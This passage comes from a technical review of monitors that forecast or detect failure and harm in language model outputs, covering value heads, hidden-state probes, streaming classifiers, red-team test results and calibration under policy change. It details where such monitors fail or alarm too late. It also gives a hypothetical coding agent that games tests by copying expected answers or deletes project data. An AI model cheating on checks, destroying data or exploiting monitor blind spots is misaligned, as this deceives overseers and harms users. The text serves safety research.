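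Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, are even more sceptical. They asked small models to write conclusions to logic problems, then compared probes with ten simple features of the finished answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. With careful labels and a 4-billion-parameter model, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe had 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. For predictions made before the answer began, four facts about the problem's size and difficulty worked better than every probe on new kinds of problem.

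In another experiment, they gave models a conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises. The smallest model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were wrong. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but much of that information was also available in the model's output. The difference between its output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered "yes" because its scores were shifted too far towards that answer, and correcting the shift with a single constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the output scores reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989.

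These models were judging a finished statement, so the experiment tests recognition rather than forecasting. In the forecasting studies, the model's ordinary confidence in its tokens predicted outcomes poorly. An operator could get something closer to Villuri and colleagues' measure by pausing the answer, asking the model whether it is on track, and comparing the scores for "yes" and "no". Wen and colleagues' self-scoring policy works in much the same way. A probe needs extra access to the network, which is justified only if it predicts better than both token confidence and this yes-or-no question.

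A probe can also seem to predict further ahead than it does. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied reasoning that mentions several candidate answers before choosing one. Just before a 4-billion-parameter model named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer, using the same hidden states, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The hidden states contained information about the next words but little about the eventual choice. This isn't a general rule, since the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate with a different model, task and probe. Han and colleagues predicted which answer would appear, not whether it would be correct, but the same effect could explain why Zhang and colleagues' probe improved so sharply just before each provisional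 answer.

### A signal that detects errors but may not control them

If hidden states show that an answer is going wrong, changing them might repair it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to improve results.

- **Steering.** They removed the direction associated with error from the hidden states during generation. The best gain was 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
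- **Selection.** They generated 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. The smaller model reached 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was right 88% of the time.
- **Retrying.** They asked the model to revise answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by 1.
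- **Patching.** They mixed hidden states from a correct solution into a new one. With an equal mix, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

The paper concludes that the signal reflects how well the reasoning is going but doesn't causally affect it. Kirin similarly reports that steering, branching from altered states, using extra computation on questions the probe marked as hard, and training a small adapter all failed to produce better answers.

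The experiments don't establish quite that much. Selection and retrying never alter the signal, so they can't show whether it has a causal role. The poor result for selection suggests instead that the probe ranks solutions to the same problem badly. Patching did alter the hidden states, but it made the output incoherent, and a patch that breaks the whole computation reveals little about one signal within it. Xu and colleagues' ablation also damaged the model severely, which weakens their opposite conclusion that the coordinates matter.

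One patching result even suggests the opposite. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But these percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, in which case the model would have solved two more problems.

A monitor only needs a signal that keeps predicting the outcome. The signal doesn't have to be causal, because an operator can stop or restart a failing answer without editing a hidden state. But if the model doesn't depend on the signal, further training might move it to other coordinates or weaken its link with success while the policy's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The policy's ordinary results then wouldn't show that the probe had stopped working. Xu and colleagues expect that their probes may need retraining when the policy changes substantially, and the probe in POISE stayed accurate while it was being retrained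 at every step.

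## Can a value estimate forecast harm as well as failure?

The critics and probes in the maths and coding experiments learned to predict success at a task, and even a perfect forecast of success may be of little use for predicting harm.

### High values can go with harm

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't, and a value model predicts this reward perfectly from the middle of each run. The outcomes of 100 runs might look like this.

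| Value | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 50 runs: the agent finds the bug and repairs it | 10 runs: the agent copies the expected answers from the test file, so the tests pass but the bug remains |
| Near 0 | 35 runs: the agent tries sensible repairs but will run out of time | 5 runs: the agent deletes the project's only copy of its data, so the tests can't run |

The value model correctly predicts the outcome of every run, including the ten in which the agent cheats and scores well, so its AUROC for failure is 1. An alarm on low value catches only 5 of the 15 harmful runs and flags 35 of the 85 harmless ones, so its AUROC for harm is 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Further training can widen the gap between the two AUROCs, because rewarding cheating trains the policy to cheat more often and the critic to predict high scores when it does.

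When an agent earns rewards throughout a task, a low value doesn't necessarily indicate failure. Suppose a game gives one point for each of ten coins and the agent has collected nine. Value counts only future reward, so it is now at most 1, although the agent has played perfectly. An alarm triggered by falling value would go off near the end of every good game. Adding the points already collected to the value solves this problem, but it doesn't help detect cheating.

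### Making harm the predicted outcome

To forecast harm, an operator can train the value model on a harm score instead of the task reward, or train it on both with a separate output for each. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 for splitting an agent's reward into several components and learning a value for each, so that people could see which kind of reward made a plan attractive to the agent.

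Separate outputs matter because a single combined value can hide harm. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests minus 1 for tampering with them, an agent that is certain to tamper and pass has an expected reward of 0, and so does an honest agent that is certain to fail. Separate outputs for passing and tampering would distinguish these two runs, which get the same score from a single value output.

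Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, scores helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators compare two answers for helpfulness and again for harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, while the harmlessness comparisons and safety marks train a cost model. The safety marks set the cost model's zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, whereas ordinary preference rewards have no meaningful zero. Both models score finished answers, so any forecasting must come from the critics that reinforcement learning trains on those scores. InferenceGuard's critic similarly has one output for safety and another for the task.

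A harm output still learns to predict only the harm that its labels record. If graders miss half of all cheating at random, a perfect predictor of their labels will give a score of 0.5 to a run that is certain to involve cheating. If they always miss one kind of cheating, it will give a score of zero to runs that involve only that kind.

StreamGuard, built by Kavumba and colleagues, is close to a pure value model for harm. For each training example, they had four language models write four continuations apiece of an unfinished response to an unsafe prompt. A separate safety model scored the sixteen completed texts from 0 to 1. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the unfinished text alone, so it can monitor a model whose hidden states are unavailable.

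Copying a response's final label to every prefix takes less compute than rollouts, but Kavumba and colleagues reject it because it would mark an opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever the response ended badly. The copied labels are still right on average, since harmless responses also begin with "The". Rollouts make the targets less noisy, and they make the score reflect how often real models continue harmfully rather than the mix of examples in a dataset.

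The timing test used 813 unsafe responses in which the unsafe sentence was marked. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a detector trained to find the point where text becomes unsafe, did so in 89.9%. Their false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%, on harmless responses chosen to resemble unsafe ones. However, an alarm could count as on time even if most of the unsafe sentence had already appeared. In 91% of the responses, the unsafe sentence was the first one, which left little chance to warn earlier. The test therefore shows that StreamGuard misses fewer unsafe responses, but not that it warns before the harm begins.

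How readily the monitor raises an alarm depends on how the sixteen scores are combined. Training it on the worst continuation's score instead of the average raised the on-time share to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. Training it on the mildest continuation's score lowered them to 82.5% and 4.1%.

### A value head trained on labelled text

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a harm predictor for Anthropic's Claude models without reinforcement learning. They started with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and restricted content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A language model without safety training then generated questions covering the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Translation and paraphrasing made the examples more varied, and a large pool of ordinary text helped limit false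 alarms.

One classifier screens the prompt and another watches the output as it appears. The output classifier is a language model with a linear value head, which gives a harm score after every token. Its training loss is

loss = c × next-token loss + Σ cross-entropy(label of the full output, score of the prefix)

where the sum runs over every prefix. The next-token loss is the usual objective for language models, and the constant c controls how strongly it restrains the changes to the network. The rest is the cross-entropy method for training a critic, with a harm label in place of the reward. The best score for a prefix is thus the share of training outputs with that beginning that turned out harmful. It is a value estimate for the mixture of texts in the training data, which may differ from what the guarded model would write.

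In use, the software stops an output the first time the score crosses a threshold, and no later score can reverse the decision. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the prediction during training from the current score to the highest score so far:

prediction = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because each update would then correct only the highest-scoring token.

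This change makes the score less like a forecast. Suppose a harmful and a harmless output share their first token, and the classifier can tell them apart with certainty from the second token on. Each output has 100 tokens. With the ordinary loss, the best score for the first token is 0.5. With the running maximum, a first score of s counts against the classifier at all 100 positions of the harmless output, but at only one position of the harmful output, where the score then rises to 1. The loss is

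−ln s − 100 ln(1 − s)

which is smallest when s = 1/101, or about 0.01. The classifier therefore learns to keep its score low until the text gives clear evidence. This protects the harmless output, but it gives up the early warning that a score of 0.5 would have provided.

Sharma and colleagues tested a pair of classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku on attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons. The classifiers raised the share of attempts blocked from 14% to 95%. They also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers to get past it, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

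The prompt classifier accounts for much of this protection. On a sample of the testers' prompts, about 14% of attempts succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% when the prompt classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The value head could only stop attempts that the prompt classifier had missed, so its smaller contribution does not show that it is the weaker classifier.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the output classifier stops text early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attempts. When only the output classifier had raised an alarm, they cut the output at the first token above the threshold and had a language model judge whether the text before the cut was harmful. It was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The share among the outputs they cut must be higher, because the 10,000 include attempts that the prompt classifier had already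 blocked.

The test measures whether the user received a usable harmful answer, which is the main concern when someone needs many detailed steps to build a weapon. It doesn't measure how early the classifier flagged the output. A classifier that flags a dangerous passage ten tokens in passes the test if those ten tokens are useless on their own. Errors in the surrounding software can also let text through after a timely flag. During the outside testing, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an output.

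### A successor that waits for evidence

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) judged each output together with its prompt, since some text is harmful only in context. They also added a linear probe on the guarded model's hidden states at every layer. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

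Two changes to training made the probe much more accurate. One is smoothing, which averages the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens before converting it to a probability, so a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

The other change is a weighted loss:

loss = Σ wₜ × cross-entropy(label of the full exchange, smoothed score at token t)

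wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

Here zₜ is the smoothed raw score at token t, and the sum in the second line runs over all scored tokens. Suppose a harmful output has raw scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, or probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.95. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the loss is only 0.06, compared with 2.7 if all three positions counted equally. The low scores before the harm appeared add almost nothing to the loss. If the same scores came from a harmless output, the confident false alarm at the third position would account for nearly all of the loss, which would be 3.0 instead of the 1.0 given by equal weights.

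Cunningham and colleagues justify the weighting with an example of two outputs that share a harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, which they consider wrong because nothing harmful has appeared yet. But 0.5 would be the correct forecast. Their choice makes sense for a monitor that stops text, since stopping both outputs at the opening would lose one harmless answer for every harmful one prevented. However, the probe then learns to recognise harm rather than predict it, so its score is no longer a value estimate.

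In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's raw scores to determine whether to block the exchange. The table compares this system with three other designs.

| System | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts |
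|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system clearly saves a lot of computation, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the system in the row above, they would have found about 1.7 in the same number of attempts.

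None of these figures measures how early a warning comes. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on about 7,000 stored exchanges and counted an alarm anywhere in an output as a successful defence, even if it came after the harmful text. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. At equal refusal rates on general conversations, the probe was nearly as accurate as the larger classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

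### Forecasts from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models leave more time for a warning because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests, cut the reasoning after each sentence, and had the models answer from that point. A judge model labelled each answer as safe (a refusal) or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of the last sentence before the cut.

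F1 measures the probe's accuracy by combining precision (the share of answers predicted to be safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe answers the probe found). For a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 tokens of reasoning, the probe had an F1 of 69 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 nano scored 52 by reading the reasoning. The reasoning can mislead a reader because a model may note that a request is illegal and then comply anyway.

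To test early prediction, Chan and colleagues applied probes trained on complete reasoning to partial reasoning. F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and they conclude that reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. The earliest forecasts were weak, since calling every answer safe would give an F1 of 43 in the 500-token test, where about 27% of answers were safe. F1 also doesn't measure how often an alarm would interrupt a harmless answer, and the test included only harmful requests.

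Still, a forecast made during the reasoning gives warning of a harmful answer before its first token. In one test, probes that had seen 30 to 40 sentences predicted the answer 50 sentences ahead with an F1 of about 50 to 60. The warning may come too late for people who can see the reasoning, because the reasoning itself often contains harmful material.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found a stronger signal much earlier. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 across four open models. They also fixed the first 20% of the reasoning and sampled eight answers from that point. On average, the answers were about as consistent as a 95%-to-5% split between refusing and complying.

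The value of a refusal may therefore approach 0 or 1 much sooner than the value of a maths answer. But the probe's signal rose sharply at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it mostly indicates which requests this model tends to accept. A model also complies when it answers a harmless question, so a harm monitor would have to judge the request as well as predict compliance.

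Differences between the models may explain why Chan and colleagues needed more of the reasoning. They studied models whose later training on maths and science had weakened their safety training, which could leave the decision to refuse open for longer. The two studies also used different measures, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

### Harm about to begin and harm already written

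*AERIC* (2026) makes a narrower forecast from hidden states, namely whether harm will begin within a fixed number of tokens. If the harm starts at token o and the horizon is H, the label at token t is 1 when

0 ≤ o − t ≤ H

and 0 otherwise. A harmless opening thus counts as safe even if harm comes much later, which avoids the score of 0.5 that Cunningham and colleagues object to. The monitor subtracts a score for signs of safe, supportive text and adds one for drift away from safe answers to the same prompt. It then smooths the total over time. The three scores have only 387 trained parameters between them, and running the monitor slowed generation by about 2.3%.

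The main accuracy tests do not measure this forecast because they use the score at the end of each response, when the text is already complete. The smoothing gives each new token a weight of 0.3, so the last ten tokens determine 97% of that score. In these tests, with one 8-billion-parameter model, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.71 on unsafe dialogue and 0.86 on harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream had 0.68 and 0.82, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

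Another test ran the monitor while the model answered harmful requests, with a threshold chosen to flag at most 10% of safe examples in separate data. On 320 requests from a standard collection, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% and withheld an average of 33 tokens from the user. But the test didn't check whether or where the answer would have become harmful, so an alarm on a refusal counted as a success, and the number of tokens withheld doesn't show how long before any harm the alarm came. About 89% of the alarms came within the first eight tokens, which suggests that the monitor was responding mostly to the request.

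In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a streaming content monitor (SCM) to mark harmful words, which is closer to pure recognition. They used a language model to find harmful sentences in about 29,000 responses, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. During training, a second output classified the whole response, and an extra loss term encouraged the two outputs to agree. In use, the software stops a response once the monitor has flagged a set number of tokens. Raising that number from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

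The monitor was about as accurate as classifiers that process whole responses, and it used only the first 18% of the tokens on average. By that point, a typical harmful response probably already contains harmful text, because harmful words in the dataset are spread roughly evenly through the responses. Such a response has about 416 words, a third of them labelled harmful, so its first 18% would be 75 words, about 25 of them harmful. Li and colleagues do report that the monitor responds to words such as "However" when they introduce harmful instructions after a disclaimer, so it may sometimes flag harmful text a few words before it begins.

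An alarm can also come before the harm because the monitor is reacting to the prompt rather than the answer. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe an output monitor that their company, Astroware AI, trained to treat tokens as safe before the harm starts and unsafe from then on. On test responses that turned harmful midway, the first version raised its alarm a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. However, its alarms depended largely on the prompt. When each of these responses was paired with a safe answer to the same prompt, the monitor flagged both answers in 45.8% of the 332 pairs, neither in 40.4%, only the harmful one in 13.9%, and only the safe one in none.

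The training data had encouraged this shortcut, because 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from their first token. Lenin and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the monitor on 106,043 new responses, which included safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. The team then averaged the weights of the original and the copy. The average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, although the monitor still missed 19.5% of harmful responses and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones.

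Averaging improved overall accuracy but made the model worse at catching harm that starts midway through a response. In an earlier round of training, the retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of these cases and the averaged model caught 47.6%, though the copy had a lower F1 on the benchmarks (76.3 against 81.0). Even when the released monitor works as intended, it gives no warning before the first harmful token. Lenin and colleagues note that when it catches a harmful response, the tokens between the start of the harm and the alarm have already been emitted.

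If a safe and a harmful answer share the same opening, any monitor that reads only the text so far must give them the same score until they diverge, so an alarm before that point stops both. To stop only the harmful answer before the harm begins, the alarm must come after the two diverge, which may leave a gap of just a few words.

For text, an operator can make up for a late alarm by delaying what the user sees. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short delay for the most severe kinds of harm. If a monitor reliably recognises harm within 20 tokens of its start, a 20-token delay lets the operator block all of it without needing a forecast.

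## What happens when the text no longer comes from the policy the value model learned?

A value model learns how often one particular policy succeeds from each prefix. Suppose a strong model would correctly finish a half-written proof 90% of the time, and a weak model 30% of the time. A value model trained on the strong model's outcomes should score the proof near 0.9, which is far too high if the weak model is finishing it. An operator who used this value model to monitor the weak model couldn't detect the error from the score, because the value model gets the same text whichever model is writing.

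Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts:

score − value under the new policy = (score − value under the training policy) + (value under the training policy − value under the new policy)

If the proof's score is 0.85, the first part is −0.05 and the second is +0.60, so the score is 0.55 too high for the weak model. Better training can shrink the first part but not the second. If a value model trained on a weak policy is used to score a strong one, the second part becomes negative, so the monitor would stop answers that were going to succeed.

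A change of policy can also increase the first part, because the new policy's prefixes may not resemble the training text. Qiao and colleagues measured both parts with a PRM built on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images and text. The PRM's training labels came from rollouts by the older InternVL2.5 models. Its errors centred on zero for new problems from a collection used in training, but were much larger for a geometry collection left out of training.

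The researchers then had a 2-billion-parameter model continue each prefix 16 times. The PRM's scores were too high on average, even on a familiar collection where the prefixes came from the original data and only the continuing policy had changed. The bias was larger on MathVision, an unfamiliar collection where the small model had also written the prefixes, so that result combines error from the new prefixes with error from the new continuing policy.

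### Overconfident process reward models

Developers often apply a published PRM to a policy that played no part in its training. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how well the resulting scores predict success. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best small open PRM on one benchmark, to score six policies' solutions to problems from MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They measured the true success rates with rollouts from each step.

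The table gives the calibration error before and after Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output. To calculate it, they grouped prefixes with similar scores, took the gap between the average score and the average success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

| Policy | MATH500 solved in one try | Error before | Error after | AIME solved in one try | Error before | Error after |
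|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the error was overestimation. Park and colleagues report that it was worse for weaker policies and harder problems. The error was larger on harder problems for every policy except the smallest. The MATH500 figures fit the claim about weaker policies, but on AIME the order is almost reversed, and the most successful policy has the largest error. All six policies fail most AIME problems, so the PRM could overrate any of them. It may detect the smallest model's obvious mistakes but miss subtler ones in the stronger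 models' solutions.

Some of the overestimation arises because the developers built this PRM to judge whether each step is correct, not to forecast success. To turn its scores into forecasts for a particular policy, Park and colleagues had the policy attempt 500 problems from the MATH training set and ran rollouts from every step. They then replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. For quantile q and measured success rate p, the loss is

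loss = q × max(0, p − score) + (1 − q) × max(0, score − p)

At q = 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. If prefixes that look alike to the PRM have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.1 at this quantile and 0.5 at the median. The lower quantile gives an operator a deliberately cautious estimate. The errors in the table use the median prediction.

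Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, apply one rule to every score. If two prefixes both score 0.8 but their true values are 0.7 and 0.2, no rule based on the score alone can correct both. The new output layer takes the PRM's hidden state as input, so its correction can also depend on the kind of question and the position in the solution. In the tests, simple corrections often worked for weak policies, where nearly all scores were too high, but they usually failed on AIME.

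Much of the improvement on AIME could come from the value model learning that these policies nearly always fail. For Llama-3.1-8B, retraining reduced the average squared error from 0.227 to 0.041. But this policy solves only about 3% of the problems, so always predicting failure would have given an error of roughly 0.03 or less. With every group of scores weighted equally, however few prefixes it contains, the calibration error for this policy fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, so the rare high scores on hard problems were still unreliable.

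Overestimation has a practical cost when the score determines how much effort to spend on a problem. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the number of answers needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 2 answers when p is 0.9 and 13 when p is 0.3. Park and colleagues applied this rule to MATH500 with a limit of 64 answers per question. With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B generated about one answer per question and got 23% right, compared with 48% when it always generated 64. With the cautious recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the allowed answers and got 46% right.

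Recalibration of this kind needs rollouts from each new policy. Qiao and colleagues avoid this by making the PRM more cautious in general. Their PRM has 20 output heads, and a small network gives more weight to the heads that best explain held-out data. A second adjustment then favours the lower scores:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−score / 0.05)

If two heads have equal weight and score a prefix 0.9 and 0.7, the lower-scoring head gets 98% of the new weight, and the final score is about 0.70. When the heads agree, the adjustment changes nothing. Averaged over four benchmarks, the method had a calibration error of 0.19 with InternVL3-8B as the policy, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary PRM. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the errors were 0.16 and 0.23, respectively.

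This caution helps only when the scores are too high. Based on the published figures, underestimates contributed more to the squared error with the new method than with the ordinary PRM, at about 0.026 against 0.015 for InternVL3-8B and 0.056 against 0.027 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The method would probably cause more false alarms with a policy much stronger than the ones that supplied the labels.

The same figures suggest that weak policies are not the only cause of overestimation. Overestimates made up 93% of the ordinary PRM's squared error on solutions from InternVL3-8B, which is not obviously weaker than the older models that supplied the training labels. Unfamiliar problems probably cause much of this overestimation.

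### What causes the mismatch, and when refitting helps

Refitting means training the value model again on recent outcomes. Whether it works depends on what has changed.

| Change | Effect | Would refitting cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy trains further | Its chances of success and its typical text both change | Yes, until the next large update |
| A different model replaces the policy | The same, often on a larger scale | Yes, with the new model's outcomes, though a probe needs training from scratch |
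| Sampling settings, length limits or tools change | The same prefix leads to different endings | Yes, with outcomes under the new settings |
| Users send unfamiliar prompts | True values stay the same, but the value model estimates them badly | Only for prompts similar to the new training data |
| The monitor stops or restarts runs | Outcomes go missing or change their meaning | No, and careless refitting can make the monitor worse |

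An ordinary value model stores information about the policy in its weights, so it goes out of date as the policy trains. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supplies this information as an input instead. Its model takes a list of questions the policy has already tried, each marked right or wrong, and predicts whether the policy will solve a new one. When the policy changes, the model needs an updated list but no further training.

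V0 was tested while three policies trained with GRPO. During the first pass through the training questions, its AUROC was 0.88–0.89, compared with 0.64–0.73 for an ordinary value model. Over all passes, the ranges were 0.88–0.91 for V0 and 0.83–0.90 for the ordinary model, so V0's main advantage came early in training. Because V0 reads only the prompt, it could warn that a policy is likely to fail a question, but it can't update that prediction as the policy writes its answer.

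A value model trained on many policies can lower its loss by learning which policies are strong, without using the question. Zhang and colleagues counter this with a second loss term, which compares a question that a policy solved with one that the same policy failed. The policy's overall strength affects both scores equally, so it can't help the model rank the two questions.

Refitting can sometimes reuse old text. During training, Wen and colleagues cut stored proofs at random points and have the current policy continue them. When they replaced the stored proofs only every ten steps in one test, the policy still reached 17.9% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, compared with 20.6% in the main run and 18.5% with GRPO. These scores measure the policy, not the critic's accuracy, but they suggest that old prefixes remain usable starting points as long as the outcomes come from the current policy.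 An operator could refit a value model in the same way, adding some prefixes written by the new policy in case its text looks different.

Some changes don't require generating new text. If the operator shortens the length limit, for example, they can relabel any saved run that exceeds the new limit as a failure.

The monitor's own interventions are harder to deal with. Suppose a monitor restarts any answer to the pen problem when its value falls below 0.5, and lets the second attempt finish. Tasks that began with "six packs" now end correctly 64% of the time instead of 25%. If the operator refits the value model on how these tasks ended, its score after "six packs" will rise to 0.64 and the monitor will stop restarting those answers. Yet an answer that continues from "six packs" will still fail three quarters of the time. The operator therefore has to label each prefix by how that attempt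 would have ended without a restart.

Once the monitor stops a run, nobody can observe how it would have ended. Counting every stopped run as a failure would train the value model as if all its past alarms had been correct. Leaving those runs out would remove the prefixes where its accuracy matters most. Where failure does no harm, the operator can let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and count each one ten times in training.

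Wen and colleagues keep a similar check during training. On problems where their method relies on the critic, they still run a quarter of the groups to the end to keep measuring the critic's error. When they removed this check, the policy's best score fell from 20.6% to 18.7% and training became slightly less stable.

### When the policy learns from the critic's scores

In all these cases the mismatch is unintended. Training can also push the policy directly towards text that the critic overrates. Whether this happens with a PPO critic depends on λ, which sets how much the policy learns from the real outcome and how much from the critic's later scores.

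With λ = 1 and no discount, each update moves the policy's parameters, on average, in the direction

E[ Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) × (R − b(sₜ)) ]

Here R is the final reward and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for token aₜ after prefix sₜ. The gradient ∇ ln π is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The baseline b(sₜ) is the critic's score for the prefix. Its average contribution at any one prefix is

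Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ ln π(a | s) × b(s) = b(s) × Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π × ∇ ln π = ∇π. The second step works because the probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1, and a constant has a gradient of zero.

In the pen problem, suppose training adjusts a single parameter, the log-odds of "four packs". The gradient of ln π is then 0.4 for "four packs", which has a probability of 0.6, and −0.6 for "six packs", which has a probability of 0.4. On average, a baseline of b contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × b − 0.4 × 0.6 × b, which is zero for any b. A bad baseline makes individual updates noisier but does not change their average direction.

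Schulman and colleagues prove this for any baseline that depends only on what came before the action. Their proof covers the plain gradient, but PPO also limits how far each token's probability can move, and that limit depends on the sign of the advantage. The cancellation is therefore only approximate once the policy has started to learn from a batch.

At λ = 0, the advantage is the critic's score after the token minus its score before it. The earlier score still cancels, but the later one depends on which token the policy chose. Suppose the critic correctly scores "four packs" at 0.90 but scores "six packs" at 0.95 instead of 0.25. The average push on the log-odds of "four packs" is now 0.24 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.012. With correct scores it would be 0.24 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.156. Training therefore makes the wrong step more common, so the monitor makes its worst scoring error more often.

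For values of λ in between, the push is

0.24 × [(1 − λ) × (0.90 − 0.95) + λ × (0.90 − 0.25)]

This is positive for any λ above about 0.07, so training with a common setting such as 0.95 would still teach the right step. But in this example the real outcome comes right after the mistake, whereas a critic may overrate a long answer for hundreds of tokens. The critic's next k scores have a combined weight of 1 − λᵏ in the advantage. With λ = 0.95, overestimated scores make up about half of the weight if they last 14 tokens, and more than 99% if they last 100.

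A critic that keeps learning from real outcomes can correct such errors, because the overrated text appears more often in its training data. The danger is greater if the critic stays fixed or learns mainly from its own scores. Han and colleagues' flow language model collapsed in this way once they froze its critic.

According to Wen and colleagues, most reinforcement learning for language models keeps λ near 1. They instead set λ to 0 on problems where they trust the critic. When they did this on every problem, the policy's score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten steps, while a comparable run that kept the per-problem check had reached 15.3% by then. On trusted problems, the critic's targets come largely from its own scores, so an overestimate can reinforce itself.

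How the critic was used in training therefore matters when an operator chooses a monitor. Training with λ = 1 does not, on average, reward a policy for raising its critic's scores, so the critic's mistakes are less likely to be concentrated in the text the policy writes. This protection disappears if a developer later uses the scores as a reward.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) examines what happens when a PRM's scores are the reward and training penalises drift from a reference model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each step a probability proportional to

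reference model's probability × exp(score / β)

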